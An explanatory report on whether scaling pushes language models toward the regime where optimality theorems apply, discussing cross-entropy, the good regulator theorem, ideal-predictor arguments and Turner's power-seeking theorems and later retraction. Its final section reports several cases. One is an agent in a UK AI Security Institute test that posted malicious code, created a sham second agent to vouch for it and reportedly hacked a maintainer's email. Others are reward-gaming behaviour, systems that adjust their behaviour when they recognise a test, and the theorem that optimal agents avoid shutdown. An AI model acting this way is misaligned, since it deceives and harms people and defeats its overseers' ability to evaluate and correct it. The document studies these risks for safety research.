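# Whether scaling pushes trained networks toward the regime where optimality theorems apply

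## Loss, scaling laws and optimality theorems

An optimality theorem is a mathematical result about what a system must do or contain if it performs its task as well as possible, or nearly so. According to some of these theorems, a successful agent must contain a model of its surroundings; according to others, it must act as though it maximised some numerical measure of value. AI safety researchers use these theorems to reason about systems that nobody has built yet. This report calls such reasoning an in-the-limit argument. It assumes that a sufficiently capable system will be close enough to optimal for the theorem to apply.

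Trained neural networks are not optimal, but they improve in a regular way as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Determining whether this improvement will make the optimality theorems apply to them requires measuring how far a network is from the optimum, and for language models the usual measure is the loss.

### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that do come next. The loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If that probability was 1, the loss is zero. If it was one quarter, the loss is 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats (the two units differ only in the base of the logarithm).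 The model's overall loss is the average loss per token over a large amount of text.

Suppose that in some body of text the words "she poured a cup of" lead to "tea" half the time, to "coffee" a quarter of the time and to "milk" a quarter of the time. A model gives tea one quarter, coffee one quarter and milk one half. It pays 2 bits whenever the next word is tea or coffee and 1 bit whenever it is milk, which averages out at 1.75 bits (1.21 nats). This average is the cross-entropy between the text and the model. A model with exactly the right probabilities would pay 1.5 bits (1.04 nats), and no choice of probabilities does better. Those 1.5 bits are the entropy of the source, the part of the surprise that comes from the text's own variability. The other 0.25 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the price of the model's mistaken probabilities. If p stands for the true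 probabilities and q for the model's, then

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its account of training on the fact that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A language model whose loss equals the entropy of text therefore gives the true probability of every continuation, at least in every context that occurs with some frequency. This determines the model's outputs but not how the network computes them, which matters because many optimality theorems are meant to support conclusions about what is inside a system.

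No predictor can reach zero loss. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that even an omniscient algorithm, which already knows the process generating the data, incurs a loss equal to the entropy, so only loss above that amount counts as reducible error. Many in-the-limit arguments use a slightly different ideal predictor. It does exact Bayesian inference with unlimited computation but has to learn the source from data, so its loss exceeds the entropy until it has seen enough.

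The entropy of text also depends on the context available to the predictor, so the phrase always means the entropy given a certain amount of context. If an earlier sentence mentioned a teapot, "tea" becomes a safer guess. On average, extra context lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) puts the floor at the entropy of the output given the input and proves that no increase in parameters, data or compute gets a model past the limit this sets. Fetching a relevant document can move the limit, because the missing information then becomes part of the input.

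### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model, the amount of training data or the computing power spent. The version that matters most here comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and described their final losses with

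L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are positive constants that the researchers fit to the measured losses. The second term shrinks as N grows, the third shrinks as D grows, and E stays constant. The exponents determine how quickly the terms shrink. If α were 1/2, for example, a model would need four times as many parameters to halve the second term.

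Hoffmann and colleagues arrive at the three terms by comparing three predictors. The first is the best possible predictor, whose loss is E. The second is the best transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with N parameters, whose loss is higher than the first's by A/N^α. The third is the transformer that training actually produces after a single pass over D tokens, whose loss is higher than the second's by B/D^β. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later kept the formula but obtained different constants. Majumdar derives a variant that keeps the constant term but adds only the larger of the two shrinking terms, rather than their sum, so whichever of data and capacity is scarcer limits the model.

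The obvious reading is that E is the entropy of text and the two shrinking terms together are the KL divergence between the text and the model. Hoffmann and colleagues write that the first term "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) had proposed the same reading for images, video and other data. It states the assumption behind this reading, which is that a transformer given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, could match the data distribution exactly. Where that assumption holds, the reducible loss measures how much a model has yet to learn. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the paper found that models with a billion parameters had a reducible loss of only a few nats per image, and might be nearly perfect models of such images.

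If transformers of every size miss some pattern in the text, their losses level off above the entropy of the text. The floor of a curve fitted to those losses, E, then includes the extra loss from the missed pattern, so a network could reach a loss of E and still not be the ideal predictor.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known optimality theorem about models is older than modern neural networks and comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970) stated its conclusion in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

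Conant and Ashby consider a system that takes a state S at random, with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. With a thermostat, S is the weather outside, R is the heating or cooling, and Z is the room temperature. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible, so that the outcome varies as little as it can. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state S with the same action R.

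The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes brought about outcome a and sometimes outcome b in the same state, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of Z more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and choosing among them at random achieves nothing. Keeping only one action for each state leaves a function from S to R.

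*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through an example with three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator chooses its action by coin toss and gets the wrong outcome half the time. The wrong outcome therefore has probability 1/6 and the usual outcome 5/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Replacing the coin toss with the right action reduces the entropy to zero.

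Conant and Ashby concluded from this that model-making had gone "from optional to compulsory" for anyone designing a regulator, and that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. Later readers have mostly found that the proof supports much less. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof implicitly assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. It also assumes that the system's state and the regulator's action fully determine the outcome, that only one distribution of outcomes is best, and that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness. The criterion of success, low entropy in the outcomes, is also odd, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would score well.

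The larger problem is the word "model", because the theorem establishes only that R is a function of S. As Wentworth observes, a regulator that copies its input satisfies this, however complicated the system is. So does a regulator that always takes the same action, in a setting where one fixed action is enough, and it is hard to see what such a regulator models. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby allow that others may do equally well while being "unnecessarily complex", and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models.

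Several authors have tried to improve on this. In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives some data about the system, decides what to store, and only then receives a second batch that determines which decision problem it faces. Suppose the possible problems are varied enough that any difference in what the regulator ought to believe would change the best action in at least one of them. Suppose also that the regulator stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally. Then what it stores is equivalent to the full Bayesian probability distribution over the system's states, which deserves to be called a model. This result requires more conditions, however, and some of them have little to do with performance. For example, low loss on the next token does not by itself show that a network stores as little information as possible.

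Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently, but the beliefs may be trivial. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) drops the requirement that outcomes be free of randomness. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, identifies the internal model principle from control theory as the theorem's rigorous counterpart. For linear systems whose rules do not change over time, the principle states that a controller that cancels a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate them. This result concerns the controller's internal structure, and it again requires perfect performance.

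### Selection theorems

Wentworth placed the good regulator theorem in a wider programme. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as one that describes what sort of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, the training of a network or competition for profit, will tend to produce across a broad class of environments. Such a theorem describes what he calls the agent's type signature: which parts it has (goals, beliefs, a model of the world), what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical or computational stuff that the agent is made of. His leading examples are the coherence theorems, according to which any strategy that no other strategy beats outright is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Selection itself need not appear in the mathematics. Many of these theorems only describe optima, and the claim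 that a real process ends up near an optimum is an extra premise. DragonGod, a pseudonymous reviewer of *Selection Theorems*, supplies a strong form of that premise, claiming that properties proved in the limit become more robust with scale, and that the limit of a process is often easier to describe than any stage on the way there. DragonGod compares this with computer science, where one can rank two algorithms on very large inputs without knowing the hardware.

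### When a theorem applies to a network

Every optimality theorem establishes its conclusion only for systems that meet its condition. Scaling therefore matters to the argument only if it makes a network meet that condition.

Some theorems require exact optimality. Under the scaling formula, no finite size achieves this, because A/N^α and B/D^β shrink without reaching zero. How much this matters varies from theorem to theorem. If the three-state regulator chooses the wrong action one time in a hundred in the troublesome state, the entropy of the outcome is about 0.03 bits, very close to the minimum of zero. But the action is no longer a function of the state, and the theorem no longer applies. Its conclusion is still nearly true here, since one can predict the action from the state almost every time, but Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't guarantee this in general. That would require a separate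 theorem that covers near-optimal regulators.

Such theorems state their condition as a bound on regret, which is how much worse a system does than the best possible policy on the same task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) sets a maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. If that rate is 10 per cent and the best policy achieves a goal 90 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 81 per cent of the time, and a finite network can meet a condition like this.

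Performance also has to be measured in the quantity that the theorem's condition uses. Scaling laws for language models track average surprise at the next token, whereas Conant and Ashby's condition concerns the entropy of outcomes, and Richens and colleagues' concerns success at goals in an environment. A falling loss curve is direct evidence about whether a theorem on prediction applies, but applying a theorem on action also requires showing that the fall in loss brings regret below the required level on the tasks the theorem covers.

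People who accept all of this still disagree about what scaling does. One view is that it moves networks toward the ideal predictor. Their loss approaches the entropy of text along a predictable curve, so theorems about ideal prediction describe the limit of scaling even if no network reaches it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, briefly expressed this view in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), agreeing that one should expect a GPT, one of OpenAI's language models, "to become much smarter than a human in the limit". Opponents reply that real networks have bounded computation, a particular architecture and a finite stock of text, and that what they approach under those constraints may be quite unlike an ideal Bayesian reasoner. A third view is that the limit matters less than this dispute suggests, because a theorem that allows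 enough deviation from optimality can apply to a network that predicts well but not ideally.

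## The case that scaling leads to the ideal predictor

Christiano's brief comment about GPTs gave no argument. John Wentworth had offered one in 2020, in an online exchange with John Maxwell about GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Maxwell thought GPT-3 had weakened an old worry in AI safety, that human values are too complex for a machine to pick up. He reasoned that if a network can learn from data what a dog is, it can presumably learn what people value. Wentworth agreed that a good enough predictor would contain everything there is to know about human values. But he denied that it would keep using "human values", or any other everyday concept, in its calculations. He based this on a claim about the best possible predictor.

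### The argument from low-level physics

Wentworth's ideal predictor starts from the laws of physics at their lowest level, simulates the world in full detail, and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. He said that the argument takes one sentence. With the implicit steps filled in, it has four premises:

1. Physical processes produce all the data that a network learns from, including the writing of text and the labelling of photographs.
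2. Bayesian updating on a correct low-level model of physics is "the unique solution with best-possible predictive power".
3. With enough data and compute, a network trained only to predict comes as close as you like to that predictive power.
4. A system that predicts as well as the unique best solution behaves as that solution does.

Therefore a network trained only to predict "will eventually behave that way", provided that scaling continues.

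If computation is unlimited, the claim about the best predictor is hard to fault. A coarser description of the world, in terms of trees or people, throws away information, which cannot improve a predictor's accuracy on average. Wentworth called this a trade-off between compute and accuracy, in which a system uses abstract concepts because it lacks the compute to predict without them.

Present networks do use human-like concepts. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, notes that many networks trained for prediction have a single neuron, or a direction in their internal activity, that responds to trees. He explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever about a mass of molecules matters to things far away from it. Noise wipes out the rest, such as the exact position of each molecule, before it can affect anything distant. A network that uses the summary therefore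 saves an enormous amount of computation and loses very little accuracy. Wentworth expected real systems to rely on such abstractions "for the foreseeable future", and he put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain a simple representation of human values at about 70 per cent. He therefore forecasts that networks will use human-like concepts while compute is scarce and drop them once it is plentiful.

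### Koalas and bridges

In the exchange, Maxwell imagined a network that has learned to recognise many animals, but no marsupials, and then receives some further training on marsupials. It soon recognises koalas, and he saw no difference in kind between this and learning human values. Wentworth replied that the training data contain labels, and that the physical process that generates the label "koala" is not the same as a koala. That process includes the labellers, with their habits and mistakes, and a system that models it will predict the labels better than one that only knows what koalas are.

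Suppose, for illustration, that the labellers get 2 photographs in 100 wrong. A network that recognises koalas perfectly and knows the error rate, but cannot predict which photographs will be mislabelled, has a loss of about 0.14 bits per photograph. A network that models the labellers well enough to predict each mistake has a loss of zero. Training for lower loss favours the second network, although the developers wanted the first. This hardly matters for koalas, but if the label is "human values satisfied", a system that aims at whatever earns the label may do something quite different from satisfying human values.

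*Alignment By Default* describes a window in which this problem would not arise. The labels would have to be accurate enough to point the system to its existing concept of human values, but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced them. Wentworth adds that the window "may not even exist".

Wentworth conceded that the networks of 2020 had nowhere near the compute needed for Bayesian updating on low-level physics. He said nobody knew when a system would stop using a concept such as "koala" directly, and that there was "just an extreme upper bound". He compared the position to a wooden truss bridge design that works for short spans and is certain to fail at some length, which nobody has calculated. Maxwell complained that Wentworth kept changing the subject from whether the bridge could be extended to whether it could carry heavy trucks. Wentworth answered that an engineer who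 wants to extend a design first finds out which part fails under load, and that asking what the ideal predictor would do is a way of finding that part. He admitted, though, that he had been conflating the claim that a method works on a weak system with the claim that it keeps working as systems grow.

### Whether the outcome depends on engineering

Maxwell's main objection was that how a system turns out depends on "specific details of how the system is engineered". If the loss counts only correct classifications, it does not favour a model that simulates the labellers over another that also classifies every koala correctly. A developer could also keep a varied collection of models that all fit the data, and have the system act only where they agree.

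Wentworth answered that if developers optimise only for predictive power, the system will discard its abstractions as soon as it can find and run something that predicts better. If they also optimise for something else, he argued, they need a criterion for it, and a makeshift criterion may fail without warning as hardware and architectures change. Keeping several models doesn't help, in his view, because the data unambiguously specify what the developers asked for, which is the label rather than the thing it stands for.

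This answer narrows the argument to systems trained purely for prediction. Even for those systems, "optimise for predictive power" doesn't specify the architecture, data format or context length. Planetary orbits are a convenient test of how much these choices matter, because the underlying physics is simple and known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that already reasons with Newton's laws. Its force predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar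 systems. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered the correct law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to the transformer's design. The transformer had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, and had to learn from scratch which positions lie next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, and added noise in training to stop errors from building up. When their transformer could see 100 past positions, it encoded the dimensions of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler's account would require, and the forces less well. When it could see only two, it encoded the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse's dimensions less well.

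This strengthens Maxwell's objection, because the context length determined which account of the orbits the network used. It doesn't refute Wentworth's claim about the optimum, since none of these networks was optimal. A Bayesian who knew Newton's laws but had noisy observations would also use the whole history to estimate an orbit. But the result does count against the idea that networks move steadily toward low-level physics as their error falls, because the ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions with a less fundamental description.

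### The simulation objective

In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher, janus, described the limit of text prediction in a way that doesn't depend on simulating molecules. In self-supervised learning, the data supply their own targets, as when a model predicts the next token of a document. According to janus, the loss then favours "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". The prior is the probability of each possible document before any of it is read. The prompt is the evidence, and the optimal output is the probability of each next token given that evidence.

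Suppose two people wrote equal shares of a body of text. After "she poured a cup of", one always writes "tea", and the other writes "tea" or "coffee" equally often. The optimal probability of "tea" after that phrase is three quarters. If the same writer completed the phrase with "coffee" earlier in the prompt, the writer must be the second person, and the probability falls to one half. Optimal prediction therefore involves inferring who is writing and, by the same reasoning, anything else about the source that affects the text.

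janus called this target the simulation objective, because one can sample a token from the model, add it to the prompt and repeat, which produces a simulated continuation. As the loss approaches its minimum, these continuations become statistically indistinguishable from real text.

janus did not think that the ideal predictor would be an agent. A model that predicts people well can produce text by characters with any goals at all, competent or hopeless, and neither the model nor its characters need become better at pursuing goals as the loss falls. If this is right, theorems about ideal action, including those on power-seeking, need some further argument before they apply to such a model. Nor does the objective fix how the network works inside. Zack M. Davis, defending janus's account against a critic, granted that language models "probably don't work by time-stepping forward a simulation".

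DragonGod, the reviewer of *Selection Theorems*, drew the most ambitious conclusion, that models trained to predict humanity's text converge in the limit on general intelligence well beyond the human level. The reasoning is that text models the world and the network models text, so the network models the world. "Dogs are mammals" is a more common sentence than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Much text also records the world fairly directly, in log files, measurements and reports of experiments, and a perfect predictor would have to capture whatever produced them. This argument works better for perfect models than for imperfect ones, since a table of phrase counts would also rank the two sentences about dogs correctly. DragonGod granted that text may fit many possible worlds, and that training may never reach the limit in practice even if it exists in principle. janus likewise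 set aside whether current methods could approach the limit, and noted that some predictions may be too hard to learn.

### From low loss to ideal behaviour

All these versions assume that a network whose loss approaches the optimum also comes to behave like the optimal predictor. For ordinary text there is a proof of something close to this. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider tests that look at a prompt and the next k tokens and try to tell a model's continuation from a real one. Let δ be the gap between the model's loss and the entropy of the text, in nats per token. The rate at which any such test flags the model's continuations can differ from the rate at which it flags real ones by at most

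√(kδ/2).

With a gap of 0.02 nats per token, the bound for a single token is 0.1, so the two rates differ by at most ten percentage points. For 100 tokens the bound is 1, which places no limit on the difference. Lowering it to 0.1 would require a gap of 0.0002 nats per token. These are worst cases, and a real model may do much better. But a gap that looks negligible on a loss curve can still allow large differences over a page of text.

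Cao and Vempala also prove that minimising the loss produces a model that no test up to a chosen size can tell from the data, even if nobody knows what the tests are. If a test could tell them apart, using it to reweight the model's probabilities would lower the loss. So no such test exists for a model that has the lowest loss for its size and would gain almost nothing from being slightly larger. The theorem concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and assumes that training finds the minimum. The required network size grows moderately with k, but the bound on the running time grows faster than exponentially.

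The guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the same source as the training text. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave it prompts that break this pattern, such as "abaa". It completed 43.7 per cent of them so that the numbers of a's and b's matched. Two other models, given extra training to encourage or discourage this, reached the same minimal loss but matched the numbers at very different rates. Such prompts never occur in the training data, so a model's responses to them don't affect the loss, and models that respond differently can all minimise it.

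A defender can reply that human text is so varied that almost no prompt has a probability of exactly zero, which makes the optimum unique. But a model can come close to the optimal loss and still predict badly in rare contexts. If a certain kind of context accounts for one token in a million, a model whose loss is 10 nats higher on those tokens has an average loss only 0.00001 nats higher. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for learning from examples in the prompt. For a particular family of text sources that have this ability, they construct models that lack it but are arbitrarily close to the source in KL divergence. As the loss converges to the optimum, the model's behaviour in any given context converges too, but it can converge last in the rarest contexts, and safety arguments are often about situations that have seldom or never occurred.

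The effect on the network's internals is even less certain. Wentworth concludes that a system will *behave* like the ideal predictor, but his claim about koalas is that it will stop *using* a concept, which doesn't follow from its outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines a class of models that includes GPT-style networks. Under a certain assumption, two models with exactly the same output probabilities have the same internal representations, up to an invertible linear transformation. This guarantee fails for models whose outputs are only very close, and the paper constructs pairs with a small KL divergence but highly dissimilar representations.

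### Thresholds and rates

Wentworth gives no threshold for "eventually". A scaling law gives the rate at which loss falls, but not the point at which modelling physics becomes more useful than modelling people. For text, that point may be very remote, because most of what molecules do never affects what people write. A predictor that already models writers well might gain only a minute fraction of a nat by simulating them in more detail, and doing so would take an enormous amount of computation.

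Wentworth could accept this, since his concern was with methods that people might keep relying on as systems grow. Not knowing the scale at which a method will fail is a good reason not to rely on it indefinitely. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that the next few generations of networks will resemble the ideal predictor. That claim would require an estimate of how far away that scale is.

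## The case that the ideal limit is the wrong guide

In a 2023 comment, Christiano granted that a predictor would be much smarter than a human in the limit, but he warned against relying on that fact. He expected AI to be transformative "well before approaching that limit". He thought that until then, what goes on inside a language model would remain an empirical question.

Christiano wanted to know whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by* predicting what a human would say. He suggested asking the model how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human reasoning, which lead to correct conclusions in the model for the same reasons that they do in people.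 In 2023 he thought that each method beat the other in some ways. A model near the ideal limit would have almost no use for the copied steps. So even if the ideal predictor thinks nothing like a person, that could be a poor description of every model that people use before AI transforms the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed in a post how hard it is to predict text perfectly. Christiano replied that he doubted this difficulty means much for a model far from perfection. Another comment in the discussion illustrates the point with a version of rock paper scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. A perfect player breaks the cipher and wins every game. A trained network that wins a third of its games is guessing, and facts about the perfect player don't help us understand it.

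### The power-seeking theorem

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions, offers a well-documented test of whether facts about an optimum carry over to trained systems. The case is unusual because the theorem's lead author later rejected his own earlier use of it.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent is in one of a finite number of states and its action fixes the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The main theorem covers the case where only the long-run average reward counts.

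Suppose an agent must go left or right. Left leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. Right leads to a junction, from which it moves to room A or room B and stays there. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so going left is optimal in two cases and going right in four. With nine rooms on the right, left would be optimal in only one case in ten.

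The proof exchanges the rewards of shutdown and room A, which makes right strictly best whenever left was strictly best. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so functions favouring right are at least as common as those favouring left, and room B makes them more common. The theorem extends this to any set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of another set, given some conditions on how the sets overlap. "Most reward functions" means most of the rearrangements of any given reward function.

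Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent can get from it across many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random draws, so going right also gains power. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single game-over state, while survival keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids dying at once. They conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

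"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that its results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But it predicts that its main conclusions will generalise, and notes that reinforcement learning aims to move learned policies toward optimality. Wentworth's argument about predictors relies on much the same premise about training.

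One of their own appendices contains an example in which the premise is little help. An agent chooses between going left and going right. Left leads to two final states that are easy to find. Right leads to three, but two of these can each be reached only by picking one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If every ranking of the five final states is equally likely, an optimal agent goes right three times in five. An agent that explores by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions. It knows of two options on the left and one on the right, so it goes left two times in three. Applying the theorem to this agent would therefore predict the wrong direction, and no feasible amount of exploration would change that.

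### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner next dropped the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces it with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker from one set of outcomes to another. The paper shows that any procedure whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable.

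The result therefore holds even for agents that often make mistakes. An agent in the three-state example might pick the best final state 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. Averaged over the six orders, it ends up in shutdown one time in three, as often as an optimal agent. So does an agent that picks a final state at random. The agent's skill doesn't affect the average, which depends only on there being two rooms and one shutdown state, and on the agent favouring a state only for its reward.

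Real training might well introduce such a bias. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also by Turner, predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to extend the power-seeking results to trained agents. It considers every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, though these goals may require different behaviour in new situations. As a simplification, it assumes that training picks one of these goals at random with equal chances, and it argues that under this assumption the results carry over to new situations.

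### Turner's retraction

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his earlier post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, explains why, and says that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. ("X-risk" is existential risk, such as human extinction.)

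Part of his argument is that in the usual modern methods, reward is used to adjust a network's parameters so that rewarded actions become more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on how far the reward exceeds the expected reward. The resulting network might have habits that used to earn reward, or a goal that happened to go along with reward during training, and neither would make it seek reward as such. If so, a result about the optimal policies for most reward functions need not hold for most trained networks.

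Turner also attacks arguments that count possibilities, drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose a network learns addition from a sample of sums. The functions that fit the sample but give wrong answers elsewhere vastly outnumber those that add correctly. If training were equally likely to produce any function that fits the sample, networks would almost never get new sums right, but in practice they do. Turner jokes in a footnote that he is "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", and cites his two power-seeking papers.

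This is a serious objection to the assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. It is not a reason to think that trained systems will *avoid* seeking power, and Turner says he is not arguing that alignment is easy. His argument also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic. Elsewhere he has said that the theorems may still be informative about a system that plans using its own internally represented goals. But he no longer infers a trained system's goals from the reward function used to train it.

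Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who posted as ricraz, had earlier told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Ngo argued that the best possible arrangement of human neurons for reproductive fitness would probably have people born knowing vast amounts of information, so studying it is no use for predicting what people do. Turner defended the optimum as a simplified case to study first, and pointed out that some training algorithms provably converge to it. Ngo replied that almost none of these proofs hold for neural networks. The proofs apply to problems small enough for a table with an entry for every state. Turner later wrote that not listening to Ngo had been "a serious error".

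### Replies to Turner

Several commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* thought it went too far. One pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In this commenter's view, the search maximises reward directly and the network is a shortcut for it, since with enough search the program's choices converge on those of the complete game tree. Go programs of this type will give up territory to make a win more secure, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin. Turner answered that AlphaZero was extremely good even without search, so most of its strength did not come from search. AlphaZero is still an exception, because more search can bring such a program closer to optimal play even if its network never changes.

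Another commenter blamed the confusion on treating "optimized for X" as if it meant "optimal for X". Researchers in 2017 and 2018 did this partly because optima are easier to reason about, and partly because they expected powerful future AI to look more like an optimum than like the systems of the day. The commenter thought the second reason had become "increasingly tenuous since GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model. A third commenter noted that a model trained to convergence, with unlimited time in a finite environment, will at least behave as if it sought reward, though this may not matter in practice.

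The reply most relevant to scaling came from someone who thought that a system optimised by training to increase reward differs only in capability from one that is itself motivated to increase it. On this view, a strong enough learner does better if it acquires general methods for raising its reward in new circumstances. Turner's account of parameter updates neither implies this nor rules it out. Turner accepted that very long training on outcomes in rich environments could be dangerous: "You train for agency, you might well get agency".

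### Never, too late, or somewhere else

Critics of arguments from the ideal limit tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that networks never reach the limit, that they reach it too late to matter, and that training leads them to a different regime.

The scaling formula already implies that networks never reach exact optimality, but this is often harmless. It becomes an objection only if the remaining gap is too large for the theorem in question. A performance curve that flattens well short of the optimum however much developers scale would be evidence of such a gap. So would a proof that closing the gap takes an infeasible amount of computation, as it may in the game with the encrypted move. The objection doesn't apply to a theorem with a regret bound if networks get within that bound.

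Christiano allows in his comment that scaling leads to the ideal predictor, but claims that networks will become powerful enough to transform the world before they are close enough to the ideal for theorems about it to describe them. A smoothly falling loss curve is compatible with either order. His comparison of forecasts gives a rough indication of which comes first. As long as a model forecasts better by imitating a human reasoner than by predicting directly, it is some way from the ideal. If direct prediction pulled ahead on one kind of task after another, the case for his claim would weaken.

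Turner and Ngo make the more radical claim that training leads networks toward something other than the ideal limit. If they are right, more compute won't bring networks closer to that limit, and a small remaining gap in performance doesn't show that they are near it. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks that had the same minimal loss but responded differently to unfamiliar prompts, which is modest evidence for this claim. A more direct test would track a property that the theorems predict, such as shutdown avoidance, as systems improve. Experimenters could train agents of increasing ability on many different reward functions, then place them in a new setting where shutdown is one of several options. If the stronger agents avoided shutdown no more often than the weaker ones, that would support Turner. If avoidance rose with ability, that would count against him, although it could have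 another cause, such as training text in which machines resist being switched off.

These claims are largely independent. For example, Wentworth's concession about compute doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that training for prediction not lead somewhere else.

### Training for high scores

Christiano has since become much more worried, for reasons that don't depend on the ideal predictor. In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the difficulty lies in training from human feedback, which gives systems an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching them to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

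This is also an argument about where training leads, but here it leads to a high score instead of accurate prediction. It is compatible with Turner's account of reward if the gaming consists of tricks that earned high scores during training. His example is an OpenAI agent that drove a boat in circles in a racing game because training had directly reinforced the circling. He contrasts this with a system that decides for itself, in a new situation, to pursue its reward.

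Christiano's own example is harder to explain as a reinforced habit. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and vouched for the code. Field says the agent also hacked the maintainer's email. The agent seems to have pursued an outcome by any means available, which Turner had said might result from training for agency. But we can't tell from one episode whether it was pursuing a score or only trying to finish its task.

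Christiano also said in Toronto that AI systems can recognise that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This complicates any test of where training leads. In the shutdown experiment, a strong agent might accept shutdown only because it recognised the test, and the result would wrongly favour Turner.

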